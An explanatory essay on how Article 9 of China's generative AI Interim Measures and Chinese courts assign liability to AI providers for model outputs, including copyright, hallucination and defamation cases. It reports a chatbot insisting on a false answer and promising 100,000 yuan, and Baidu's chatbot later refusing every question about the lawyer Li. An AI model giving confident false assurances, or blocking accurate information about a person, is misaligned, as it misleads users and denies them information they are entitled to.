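# Content-producer responsibility for generative AI providers under Article 9 of China's Interim Measures

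## What does Article 9 say, and how did it change from the draft?

China regulates public chatbots, image generators and similar services through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which has 24 articles. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家互联网信息办公室), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 9 gives every provider of such a service the responsibility of a "network information content producer". In Chinese internet regulation, that term means whoever makes, copies or publishes material online, as distinct from the platform that carries it. So, for some purposes at least, a company that runs a chatbot is treated like a person who writes a post on a social network.

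The content-producer label could impose duties that a provider owes only to regulators, or it could also make the provider liable to the people its outputs harm. Chinese scholars disagree about which it does, and the Supreme People's Court did not issue Opinions on AI disputes until September 2026.

A company owes an administrative duty to the state, which enforces it with warnings, orders, fines or suspensions, whereas civil liability is owed to a particular injured person who sues. The ordinary civil rule, in Article 1165 of the Civil Code, is fault liability, which makes a person liable for harm caused through their fault and normally requires the claimant to prove that fault. Online intermediaries, which the Code calls network service providers, are also subject to a notice rule in Article 1195. After proper notice that a user is infringing someone's rights, they must promptly take necessary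 measures or share liability for the harm that follows. The Code has no category called "content producer", so the label alone does not determine which rule applies to an AI provider.

### The four obligations in Article 9

In the official Chinese text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), Article 9 is two short paragraphs long. In English it comes to this:

- Providers must, in accordance with law, "bear the responsibility of a network information content producer".
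- They must perform "network information security obligations".
- Where personal information comes into it, they bear the responsibility of a personal information processor, again in accordance with law, and must protect that information.
- They must sign a service agreement with users who register, setting out the rights and duties of both sides.

The words "in accordance with law" (依法) are important to producer responsibility because Article 9 does not list a producer's duties and the Measures do not define "producer", so the duties have to come from other rules. The security obligation is equally unspecified. "Network information security" probably refers to the Cybersecurity Law chapter of that name, which covers personal data and the removal of banned content.

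Article 9's personal information clause is easier to interpret than its "content producer" clause, which is not backed by comparable rules. "Personal information processor" is the Personal Information Protection Law's term for whoever decides why and how to handle personal data, roughly the European "controller". Article 7 of the Measures requires consent or another legal basis for personal data in training sets. Article 11 forbids providers from collecting unnecessary personal information, and from unlawfully keeping identifying inputs or passing on users' inputs. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a processor that causes harm must pay damages unless it proves that it was not at fault.

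The service agreement binds the company and its registered users. If a chatbot's output defames someone who never opened an account, that person has no contract to sue under.

### Who counts as a provider

Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to offer generative AI services, including through a programming interface (API), whether or not they built the model. In a case the CAC published in September 2026, a company in Jiangsu ran two websites that answered users' questions by calling other firms' models through their APIs. The local regulator ordered corrections and issued a warning because the company had skipped the security assessment required for services able to influence public opinion. HexCode (2026) concluded in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases* that a company cannot assume that all compliance duties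 rest with the upstream model provider.

Under Article 2, the Measures apply to generative AI services for the public in mainland China. They exclude companies, universities, research institutes, trade associations and cultural bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. For example, they don't cover a bank's in-house assistant or a laboratory's unreleased model. It is less clear whether they cover a developer that sells API access only to other businesses, since Article 22 includes APIs but Article 2 still requires a service to the public. Separate state rules for news publishing, film production or literary and artistic creation take precedence over the Measures.

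### The 2020 Provisions: producers and platforms

The term "network information content producer" comes from an older CAC text, the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem (国家互联网信息办公室, *网络信息内容生态治理规定*, 2019), in force since 1 March 2020. Hao (2024) gives an English version, *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*. Article 41 defines a producer as an organisation or individual that makes, copies or publishes online content, and a platform as a service provider that offers the means of spreading it.

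Article 4 requires producers to obey the law, respect public order and good morals, and avoid harming the national interest, the public interest or other people's lawful rights. Article 5 encourages them to make seven kinds of approved content, the first of which is content promoting Xi Jinping Thought. Article 6 forbids them to make, copy or publish eleven kinds of illegal information, including attacks on basic constitutional principles, threats to national security, rumours that disturb economic and social order, obscenity, insults, defamation and breaches of privacy. Article 7 requires them to take measures to prevent and resist nine kinds of "adverse" information, such as sensational headlines, celebrity gossip, sexual innuendo and gore.

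Platforms have more duties, and these are more organisational. They must run systems for user registration, account management, review before publication, comment moderation, real-time inspection and emergencies. They must also appoint a person in charge of content governance, hire enough qualified staff, offer a complaints channel and write an annual report. When a platform finds illegal or adverse information, Article 10 requires it to act at once, keep records and tell the authorities.

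A producer is responsible for the content it makes, while a platform is mainly responsible for how it manages content made by others, although Article 10 also flatly forbids platforms to spread any of the eleven illegal kinds. The penalties differ more sharply. Regulators deal with platforms directly, but Article 34 leaves a producer who breaks Article 6 largely to the platform, which may warn the producer, restrict functions, suspend updates or close the account. This arrangement suits a blogger, but it fits poorly when a company like ByteDance or Baidu runs the chatbot itself and has no platform above it.

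The Provisions' only sentence on damages is in Article 40. Anyone who breaches the Provisions and causes loss to others bears civil liability "according to law". An injured person must therefore rely on civil law, because the Provisions set no separate test for when a producer must pay.

The 2020 Provisions appear to be unamended. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists their adoption in December 2019 and their entry into force, but no later change. They may still be affected by changes to one of their legal bases, the Measures for Internet Information Services. The CAC reopened consultation on a rewrite of those Measures in July 2026, and the comment period closed on 2 August. The rewrite would expand the Measures from 27 articles to 94 and gather scattered duties, including those on generative AI, into one framework, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet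 rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). According to a summary by the financial outlet Yicai (第一财经), *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the draft has a single ban on making, copying, publishing and transmitting prohibited content, and a new section on "intelligent information services". If the ban survives, the distinction between producer and platform might matter less to regulators.

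### What the label requires in practice

Article 4 of the Interim Measures bans both providers and users from generating content that incites subversion, separatism or ethnic hatred, promotes terrorism or extremism, or is violent or obscene. It also bans "false and harmful information" that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, and protects other people's likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and personal information.

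A human writer can obey such a ban by not writing the prohibited content, but a provider cannot foresee every output, so it has to comply through engineering work on training data, filters and testing. The CAC's account of its 2026 campaign against AI misuse is consistent with this. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the services Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of both training data and output.

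Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, stop transmitting it and remove it. The provider must then correct the fault, for example by training the model further, and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn them, restrict functions, or suspend or terminate their service. It must also keep the records and report the activity. The service agreement under Article 9 gives the provider a contractual ground for cutting the user off.

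These duties closely resemble the platform duties in Article 10 of the 2020 Provisions, and the complaints channel in Article 15 of the Measures also matches a platform duty. The provider is therefore called a producer but does much of the daily work of a platform. In *新规出台,如何推动生成式人工智能发展向上向善* (李, 姚 and 欧, 2023), a newspaper discussion published soon after the Measures came out, Li Aijun compared Article 14 to a "safe harbour", a rule that shields an intermediary if it meets set conditions. The comparison fits in that Article 14 applies once the provider discovers illegal content. But the article does not expressly exempt providers from liability or tell courts to dismiss claims against those that acted promptly.

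Article 21 provides only for public-law penalties. Authorities first apply the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. Where those laws and administrative regulations contain no penalty, authorities may issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the breach within a set time. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service. Police penalties and criminal prosecution remain possible. Unlike the 2020 Provisions, Article 21 has no sentence on civil liability. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026) reports that an amended Cybersecurity Law, with revised liability provisions and a new article on AI, took effect on 1 January 2026.

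By early September 2026, the CAC's campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua. In April the regulator had penalised CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for missing AI labels, and TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) lists the Interim Measures among the rules they broke. No published account of these penalties, or of the Jiangsu case, cites Article 9. The closest case on its facts appears in MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025), which describes an operator in Chongqing whose chat function had generated prohibited material. But the regulator's stated complaint was that the operator had failed to set up the required security and content-moderation systems, which sounds more like a platform's failing than a content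 producer's.

### From the April 2023 draft to the final text

The CAC published the draft for comment on 11 April 2023. An English translation is available as AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), and the Beijing law firm Han Kun marked up every change in 汉坤's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023). The main differences are these:

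| Subject | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Producer clause | Art. 5: providers bear responsibility as producer of the content the product generates | Art. 9: providers bear, in accordance with law, the responsibility of a network information content producer |
| Accuracy of output | Art. 4: output must be "true and accurate" | Art. 4: providers take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
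| Training data | Art. 7: providers answer for the legality of sources and must be able to ensure accuracy and diversity | Art. 7: providers use lawfully sourced data and models, and take effective measures to improve accuracy and diversity |
| Real-name registration | Art. 9: users must give their real identity | No such rule |
| Retraining after a bad output | Art. 15: within three months | Art. 14: no deadline |
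| Fines | Art. 20: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for refusal to correct or grave cases, where other laws have no penalty | Art. 21: no separate fine; fines under other laws remain |
| Research and internal use | Art. 2: no express exclusion | Art. 2: outside the Measures unless the public gets the service |

Only a few words of the producer clause changed. The draft treated the provider as the producer of whatever its product generated. The final text gives the provider a producer status that already existed in regulation, adds "in accordance with law", and lists the security obligations alongside it. The mention of APIs moved to the definition in Article 22, so API services are still covered.

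The draft wording would have helped a claimant more, since a person defamed by an answer could have relied on it to call the provider the answer's producer. Under the final wording, the claimant must first show what a content producer's responsibility includes. But the draft did not mention damages either, and its penalty article was as administrative as the final one, so the change was not a switch from civil to administrative liability. The final clause may even be stricter on providers in one respect, because it brings in the detailed lists in the 2020 Provisions. For example, the drafters deleted a ban on output that might upset economic or social order, but the 2020 Provisions still forbid producers to spread rumours that do so.

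Nearly all the changes around the clause reduced providers' obligations, though sometimes by less than summaries suggest. Library of Congress' *China*, a legal notice from July 2023, reports the removal of language that made providers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data sources. That sentence was removed, but Article 7 still requires data and base models to come from lawful sources. The draft's Chinese wording on research is ambiguous and could mean research in general or only research that leads to a public service. The final text resolved this in developers' favour.

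Officials explained the Measures in general terms in a published question-and-answer text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. They cited a Politburo call to foster general-purpose AI while guarding against its risks, and named disinformation, privacy, data security and bias as the problems to address. They said the approach gives equal weight to development and security. Their summary of the service rules covers labelling, minors' over-reliance, illegal content and complaints, but not producer responsibility.

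Commentators said more about the surrounding changes. In *平衡与发展*, three Han Kun lawyers, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), attributed the softer rules on training data and accuracy to industry feedback and the technical limits of the time. They suggested that the CAC dropped real-name registration because these services mostly hold conversations rather than publish, and because a provider behind an API can hardly check who the end user is. That reasoning is slightly at odds with a label borrowed from publishing, although making content is enough to meet the 2020 definition. The lawyers also welcomed the removal of the much-disputed three-month deadline. They overstated the changes when they treated the duty to stop generation on discovery as deleted, because Article 14 keeps it.

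PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) presents the removal of the fine and the power to terminate a service as a way to balance regulation with technical progress by first guiding companies to correct problems. 川島's *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025) describes the whole revision as an abrupt turn from a text dominated by control to one with more regard for innovation. That account fits most rows of the table, but it explains the producer clause less well, because the drafters could have deleted the clause along with the fine and the deadline. Instead, they reworded it without giving a public reason.

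## How do Chinese legal scholars read the producer label?

Chinese legal scholars mostly do not think an injured person can sue under Article 9 itself. Rather than rely on its producer label, they argue about which Civil Code category fits an AI provider. The category can determine whether a provider may be liable for the first harmful output or only for failing to act after a complaint.

Cheng Xiao (2026), a law professor at Tsinghua University, gives a hypothetical in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, an article on AI and the right to reputation. A user called Zhang asks a chatbot whether the authorities punished the actor Li for tax evasion, and the chatbot wrongly answers that they did. No third party wrote the false answer, Zhang only asked a question, and the company could not have known that its model would produce it.

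### Can a ministry-level rule create civil liability?

The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which rank below statutes and the State Council's administrative regulations. China's Legislation Law reserves the basic institutions of civil law for statutes, so a regulator has little power to create a new ground for damages.

Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, raises a related objection in copyright law. He finds the Measures inconsistent because Article 22 defines a provider as someone who offers a service, while Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of content. He also argues that neither the Measures nor the 2020 Provisions, from which the producer label comes, can directly settle a copyright dispute, because both rest on public-law statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. He accepts that blurring the line between content and service may help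 the state protect national security and the public interest, but he thinks a court in a private dispute must look at what the provider actually did.

This seems right about direct liability, although not all of the parent statutes are purely public law. Article 1 of the Measures also names the Personal Information Protection Law, which has its own damages rule. That rule helps people whose personal data a provider has mishandled, but not a novelist whose work a model reproduces.

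The Measures can still affect a civil case indirectly, through the test for fault. Cheng argues that when the law requires a provider to keep output accurate or prevent harmful content, a court can treat a breach of that duty as negligence in itself. He includes duties in the Interim Measures. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, likewise expects a provider's fault to consist mostly of breaching protective rules, such as the Article 7 duty to use lawfully sourced data or the Article 8 duty to write clear rules for data labelling. Liability would then arise under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, with the Measures supplying the standard of conduct.

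Cheng limits this route by treating the duties as duties of conduct rather than result, so a provider that took the required steps has not breached them merely because its model produced a false sentence. Cheng and Xu also both rely on specific duties rather than the producer clause. Neither reads Article 9 together with the 2020 Provisions, which flatly forbid producers to make defamatory content. A claimant could try that argument, and every defamatory output would then look like a breach, which would bring fault liability close to strict liability.

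### Control over the model and the user's prompt

The Civil Code's rules for intermediaries, including the notice rule, are written for cases where a user committed the infringement. Under Article 1197, an intermediary is also jointly liable with the user if it knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing. An AI provider would prefer to be covered by these rules, because otherwise it answers for its own conduct from the start.

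Cheng puts it outside them. Developers choose the training data and have it labelled to their instructions, which affects the accuracy and slant of what the model later produces. They also choose the algorithm and training objective, which determine the probabilities the model uses to compose an answer. Cheng thinks the law imposes duties on developers because they shape every output in advance, even though they do not intervene in each one. He concludes that the output is the provider's own act. The provider cannot rely on the notice rule, but it is liable only if it was at fault. For a person like Li, this is close to what the producer label suggests, although Cheng bases it on control and on Articles 4, 7, 8 and 14 of the Measures, not on Article 9.

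Xiong draws the opposite conclusion from the way generation works, and keeps the provider in the category of network service providers. Xiong argues that the provider did not store the disputed content beforehand or push it to anyone. It cannot decide which elements an answer will contain, and the same prompt may give different results. A company that runs someone else's model took no part in training it. The user, rather than the provider, publishes the result. Xiong therefore applies the existing copyright rules for storage platforms and for search and link services by analogy.

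A provider cannot foresee each output, as Xiong rightly says, but that matters more to whether the provider is at fault than to whether the output is its own act. An article is still the newspaper's even if the newspaper could not have foreseen the reporter's mistake. The comparison with search is also weaker than it looks. Yao Zhiwei, as cited in Cheng's survey of the Chinese debate, argues that an AI search service writes an answer, even when it draws on other websites, whereas an ordinary search engine supplies links. Zhou Xuefeng also regards a language model's output as information that the provider created and published.

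There is some evidence that training data can cause harmful outputs. *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对*, by a working group at Renmin University's law school (2026), cites an experiment on GPT-2, an early language model. At least 604 of 600,000 generated texts (only about 0.1 per cent) contained passages copied word for word from the training data. The users had not supplied these passages, some of which included personal details.

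Xiong's point about publication depends on copyright law, and he applies it only there. The right at issue covers making a work available to the public, which a private answer to one user may not do. Harm to reputation requires only one reader other than the victim, so in Cheng's example the harm is complete when Zhang reads the answer. Xiong's argument would need much more support before it could protect a provider against a claim by Li.

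The argument from the user's prompt is strongest when the user has asked for the harmful content. Cheng borrows four prompts about an invented man, Brian Lee, from the American scholars Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley. The first asks what the chatbot can say about Lee, and the second asks which crimes he committed. If the chatbot answers either with an invented robbery, it has made a false statement of fact. The third asks for a story in which Lee commits a robbery. The user knows the story is fiction, so the provider has not defamed Lee, though the user may be liable for passing it on as true. The fourth asks for facts to support the claim that Lee committed a robbery on a particular night. Cheng finds this case unclear because the output may be material for a story or invented evidence for something the user believes.

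These examples suggest that a court should weigh the prompt case by case, since no single category for providers would suit all four. They also allow for the possibility that the user is at fault. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) argue in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* that users ordinarily have a duty to label AI content and check results.

### A new category of provider

Some scholars think neither existing category works. In an earlier article that Cheng discusses, Xu Wei argued against classing AI companies as content providers, partly because they have less control over output than a publisher does and partly because Chinese law has few liability rules for content providers. *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构*, an article in Xihua University's journal, proposes a "new type of network service provider" that would be subject to fault liability and have duties to respond to complaints and prevent harm.

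The Renmin group would also create a separate category, and would vary the duties within it according to a company's control over the model and its users. A company that trained its own model controls the data and the training, so it should take more care over both. One that trained an existing model further answers mainly for that further training, and one that uses a third party's model has the least control over it. A company that sells API access to app developers can seldom see what the final users do, whereas one that serves the public directly can monitor and restrict them.

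The proposal differs from the Interim Measures, which give every provider the same label. The Jiangsu firm that ran its websites on other companies' models would still have duties, but few would concern training. The proposal is fairer to small firms. But an injured person would have to find out who trained the model, who hosted it and who built the app, and the companies hold most of that information.

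The group proposes requiring providers to keep prompts, outputs and generation logs and disclose them in a dispute. If a provider refuses, the court may presume that it was at fault. Liability would then depend on who caused the infringement. The provider would be liable if infringing training data and weak precautions led to the output and the prompt was only loosely related to it. The user would be liable if the model merely repeated infringing material from the prompt, and they would be jointly liable if both contributed.

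### When the provider would have to pay

Yang Xianbin (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, comes closest to the text of Article 9. He regards the provider as both a content producer and a platform manager, with a duty of safety that includes reviewing content. A provider that breaches this duty would normally have supplementary liability. The direct wrongdoer pays first, and if that person cannot pay in full, the provider pays a share that matches its own fault. The provider may then recover its payment from the wrongdoer, except in some cases where it failed to review both the material going in and the content coming out. If the provider knew or should have known of the harm, Yang would make it jointly liable, so the victim could claim the whole sum from it, and would also allow punitive damages.

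Yang's scheme suits a case where someone uses a chatbot to produce a libel and then spreads it. It is harder to apply when a user like Zhang asks an innocent question, because there is no other wrongdoer to pay first. Yang treats the provider as a producer, but his default remedy applies to people who failed to prevent someone else's wrong. Zhang Hongtao and Zhang Han (2024), in *生成式人工智能产品责任认定研究*, also borrow the safety duty of those who manage public places, and they reject extending the safe harbour by analogy. But they use the duty to judge whether the provider was at fault, which does not require a second wrongdoer.

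Xu Wei (2024), in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, starts instead from the notice rule, which lawyers often call a safe harbour. Xu argues that the Chinese rule sets out when a provider is liable for failing to act, rather than granting an immunity. An AI company therefore doesn't have to show that it belongs to a protected class, and the rule can apply to it directly, without the analogy that Xiong needs. The wording of Article 1195 is still an obstacle, because it concerns users who commit a wrong through the service, and Zhang has committed none.

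Xu also adapts the procedure to chatbots. Someone other than the victim may file the complaint, which can identify the content with a conversation record or a screenshot. Deleting one answer achieves little, so the provider's main duty is to stop the model from producing the content again. The extent of this duty depends on the business model and the state of the technology, and Xu thinks it should expire after a time. If the provider cannot reproduce the content, it must tell the person who complained.

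Xiong would ask less of providers. He would require them to modify the model only when a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content, because he did not think developers could trace an occasional near-copy to particular training data. In other cases, they would mark disputed output as possibly infringing and give users a way to contest complaints. He would still hold that a provider that steers users towards infringing prompts should have known that infringement would follow. To have the model modified, a copyright owner would need to find a prompt that reliably reproduces the infringing content, and the owner would usually get nothing for copies that appeared before the complaint.

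In Cheng's view, a claimant can sue over the first output but may still lose on fault. If the provider met its legal duties, the court asks whether the provider could have prevented the error with the technology available at the time. If the user had not switched on web search, the court should allow for how hard it is to eliminate invented answers. With search on, the provider resembles someone who republishes others' material and must make reasonable checks. A genuine web page that supports the statement is enough, even if the page is wrong, but a made-up source shows negligence. Li might therefore recover nothing for an error that the available technology could not prevent. He could still demand that the provider stop, because such claims do not require fault.

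Other proposals would ease the burden of proof. Xu (2025) notes that one expert draft of an AI law presumes fault, while a rival draft does so only for "critical" AI. He also cites an article of his own on liability without any fault.

### Redesigned safe harbours

Two pairs of scholars would write new conditions for immunity instead of extending the existing ones. Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (2024), in *论生成式人工智能版权侵权"双阶"避风港规则的构建*, propose legislation for a two-stage copyright safe harbour. A provider could train on works without permission, and would not have to make the model unlearn them, if it disclosed information, respected owners' reservations of rights, took no direct profit from the works and paid into an overall compensation scheme. At the output stage, it would have to handle complaints, remove duplicate copies from the data, correct overfitting (a model's tendency to memorise its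 training examples), resist malicious prompts and filter works on request. Copyright owners would give up some individual claims in return for compensation and these precautions. The conditions are much more demanding than a duty to answer complaints.

Wang Chongmin and Gu Jiayuan (2026), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者避风港规则的类型化重构*, grade a provider's duties by how far the output departs from the user's input. If the model barely alters what the user supplied, the provider would have to warn of the risk and block infringing content promptly. For output that expresses the input differently, they propose a complaints procedure with tougher steps for repeat infringement. For output that creatively transforms the input, the provider would be liable only if it knew of the specific infringement.

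The grading makes sense for copying, since a near-duplicate is most likely to infringe, but it would work badly for harm to reputation. A user might ask only what a chatbot can say about Brian Lee, and the chatbot might invent a robbery that nothing in the prompt suggested. Lee would then probably have to prove that the provider knew of that specific falsehood, even though this is the kind of case where the model contributed most.

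### How much a claimant could recover

Even a successful claimant might receive little. Xu (2025) argues that providers are usually at most negligent when a model generates harmful content, because they can foresee that some harmful output will occur but not what it will be. A chatbot conversation also reaches few people, and victims can seldom prove a financial loss. Xu therefore favours modest awards, perhaps with a statutory range for harm to personality rights such as reputation and privacy. Xu would usually exclude damages for emotional distress, which require serious harm under Article 1183, unless the provider ignored a proper complaint. A third party who misuses the output would be liable for the resulting losses.

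Xu is more generous to victims on some other points. He would let a court award compensation for future repetitions if they are likely and the provider cannot readily prevent them. The court could also order the provider to send a correction to the users who saw the false answer. He would treat false output as initial evidence of damage to reputation, leaving the provider to show that there was none. Cheng is stricter when only the victim has seen the answer. He thinks this is normally not publication, unless others have probably received the same answer, as may happen when the victim is a celebrity.

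Xu concedes that low damages awards will not push companies to prevent harm. A model may injure many people slightly, few of them will sue, and each can claim only a small sum. He concludes that administrative penalties must supplement damages. On this account, companies' duties to regulators would be the main means of preventing harm, even where civil liability exists.

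## Do Chinese courts hold providers liable for what their models generate?

Chinese courts have held AI providers liable in some cases and cleared them in others, and successful claimants have received little or no money. The reported reasoning in the leading civil cases is based on copyright law, the Civil Code and specific duties in the Interim Measures, not on the producer clause in Article 9.

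### Copyright: the two Ultraman cases

The Chinese licensee of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, is a Shanghai company that sued two AI platforms. The Guangzhou Internet Court gave the first ruling on 8 February 2024, in case (2024) Yue 0192 Min Chu 113. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe the defendant as a platform with AI chat and image generation, which drew Ultraman when a user's prompt contained the name. The defendant had not trained the image model and used another firm's through an API. The court still held that the defendant had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the character.

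The licensee claimed 300,000 yuan, and the court considered fault before it set damages. It based the duty of care largely on the Interim Measures and found three breaches. The company had no complaints channel, which Article 15 requires. It had not warned users against infringing copyright, a duty the court linked to Article 4, and it had not labelled its images, as Article 12 requires. The court awarded 10,000 yuan, including the licensee's expenses. It also ordered the company to filter prompts more thoroughly, because related keywords still produced images of Ultraman after the company had blocked some keywords. It did not order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model.

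This is the indirect route to liability that Cheng and Xu describe, though the duties are only loosely related to the harm. A complaints channel might have led the company to block the prompts sooner, but labelling the pictures would not have made them less similar to Ultraman.

In the Hangzhou case, users supplied the infringing material. The platform let them upload pictures, train a small add-on model on them and share it, so that other users could generate the same character. Some had done this with Ultraman. The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the platform had helped its users infringe, and awarded 30,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling in December 2024, in case (2024) Zhe 01 Min Zhong 10332. The courts treated the platform as an intermediary that should have known of the infringement, rather than as the maker of the pictures. They judged its fault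 by several factors:

- the nature of the service;
- how famous the work was, and how obvious the infringement;
- the harm that might follow, given that anyone could reuse a shared add-on model;
- how the platform made its money;
- whether it had taken reasonable steps to prevent infringement.

Ma and colleagues see a consensus in rulings from Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai that a platform does not infringe directly if users upload the data, write the prompts and publish the results, and that it need not screen uploads or prompts in advance. In the Shanghai case, the platform was not indirectly liable either. But the consensus doesn't cover a provider whose own service can generate the character from a prompt alone, as in the Guangzhou case. Xiong's proposal to treat AI providers like storage or search services therefore matches the Hangzhou ruling much better than the Guangzhou one.

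A later case concerned an AI search service whose top result for two television series was a link to pirated copies. The claim and the appeal both failed, according to 齐鲁晚报's *AI搜索引擎搜出盗版视频，平台是否担责？最高法解读*. The link came from the public web, and existing technology could not recognise it as infringing. The company had also filed its model and algorithm with the regulator, and it dealt with the link promptly once it knew about it. Companies owe the duty to file to the state, but here the filing also helped the company show that it had taken care.

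### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave inaccurate information about one of the campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After the user showed it the university's admissions page, it acknowledged the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan, 浙江法治报 (2026) reports. The court dismissed the claim. The lawyer Ivy Liang dates the ruling to January 2026 and notes that neither side appealed, while CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates it to December 2025.

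The court held that the chatbot's "promise" did not form a contract because an AI system is not a person in civil law and cannot express an intention to be bound. It also refused to treat the chatbot as the company's messenger, agent or representative. The company had never indicated that it would honour whatever its model generated, so the user had no good reason to rely on the promise.

The user also had to show fault. Under Chinese law a producer of defective goods can be liable without fault, but the court classed the chatbot's output as a service rather than a product, as Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* explains. It reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no single fixed use, that there is no workable quality standard for everything it might write, and that its text is not usually physically dangerous in the way a faulty appliance is. The court also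 thought that liability without fault would burden companies for outputs they could not fully foresee or control. It therefore applied the fault-based rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code.

To decide whether the company was at fault, the court ranked its duties:

1. For content that the law prohibits, the provider has a strict duty of review.
2. It must warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, with stronger warnings where a mistake could endanger someone's life or major interests.
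3. For accuracy in general, it must take the technical measures common in the industry, but it does not guarantee a correct answer.

The company had used such measures and displayed warnings, and CTILS reports that this was enough to meet its duty of care. The user also had not proved any actual loss. The ranking's treatment of accuracy follows the final text of Article 4 of the Measures. Under the stricter wording of the April 2023 draft, the user would have had a better argument that the company had breached its duty, but would still not have proved a loss.

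### The invented conviction

Jiang Peishan, writing in the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, contrasts the Hangzhou ruling with a case in which a provider was liable after its AI invented a crime. The article, *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), does not name the parties, but its description fits Li Xiaoliang's suit against the search company Baidu. Chinese media call that suit the country's first defamation case over a large AI model.

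In September 2024, Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, found that Baidu's search suggestions linked his name to prison. On 30 September, a search for how many years "lawyer Li Xiaoliang" had been sentenced to produced an AI answer stating that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion. The answer appeared beside a photograph of Li in his lawyer's robes. It linked to a criminal judgment against someone else with the same name, according to 红星新闻's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026). For a different question, the same feature had correctly answered that Li was still in practice and that there was no evidence that he had been in prison.

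Baidu argued that the material came from other websites, that the error was a rare accident caused by immature technology, and that Li's prompt had led to it. It also claimed protection as a neutral technology provider. Li replied that he had clicked on phrases Baidu itself suggested. The trial court in Nanjing's Jiangbei New Area found that Baidu had used AI to combine text and a photograph into content that clearly referred to Li and damaged his reputation. It held Baidu at fault, though not for the search suggestions, and the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision.

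Li had asked for the removal of all the false information, an apology on Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost working time, and damages for emotional distress. He won a written apology but no money. According to 法治网's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), the courts limited the remedy to this because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken remedial steps. The first reason is a weak basis for refusing compensation because it bears more on fault than on loss, and the courts had already found Baidu at fault. Baidu apologised only after Li applied for enforcement, and its request for a retrial was pending as of 22 September 2026.

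The ruling is closer to Cheng's view than to Xiong's, because the courts treated the answer as something Baidu had made. Xu Minchuan, a law professor quoted by 法治网, concludes from this that a platform safe harbour could not apply. Xu also argues that a false criminal record is a foreseeable kind of harm that Baidu could have guarded against, even if it could not foresee this particular answer. That argument helps reconcile the ruling with the Hangzhou case. The university applicant could check the answer against an official page and lost nothing, whereas Li could not warn everyone who might search for his name. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reads the appeal ruling as a signal that providers are responsible for harmful output, though not strictly liable for it. The reported reasoning does not mention Article 9 or the producer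 label.

The remedy also led Baidu's chatbot to stop answering questions about Li. When 红星新闻 asked who he was, the chatbot replied that it had found nothing directly relevant, though it answered questions about other lawyers. Blocking a name is an easy way to prevent a repeat, but it also hides accurate information about Li, a practising lawyer, and about anyone who shares his name.

### The Supreme People's Court's Opinions

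Zhao observes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that by 2026 Chinese courts had sometimes reached different outcomes in AI cases. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (SPC, 最高人民法院) issued guidance for all courts, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, usually called the Opinions.

Article 3 makes fault liability the default. Courts may impose liability without fault, or presume fault, only where a statute expressly provides for it. In judging fault, they should consider how the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and what risks it posed. They should also look at the precautions that developers and providers took, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. 人民日报's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) explains the default as a way to avoid heavy liability early in the industry's development.

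Sun Haoliang, a law professor, notes in *规则转译* (2026) that the Opinions apply product liability to physical AI products such as self-driving cars. Generative AI mostly outputs information and does not directly injure anyone, so providers are normally liable only if they are at fault. In Sun's reading, medical or financial uses call for more care but do not change the basis of liability. This broadly extends the Hangzhou court's position to the whole country.

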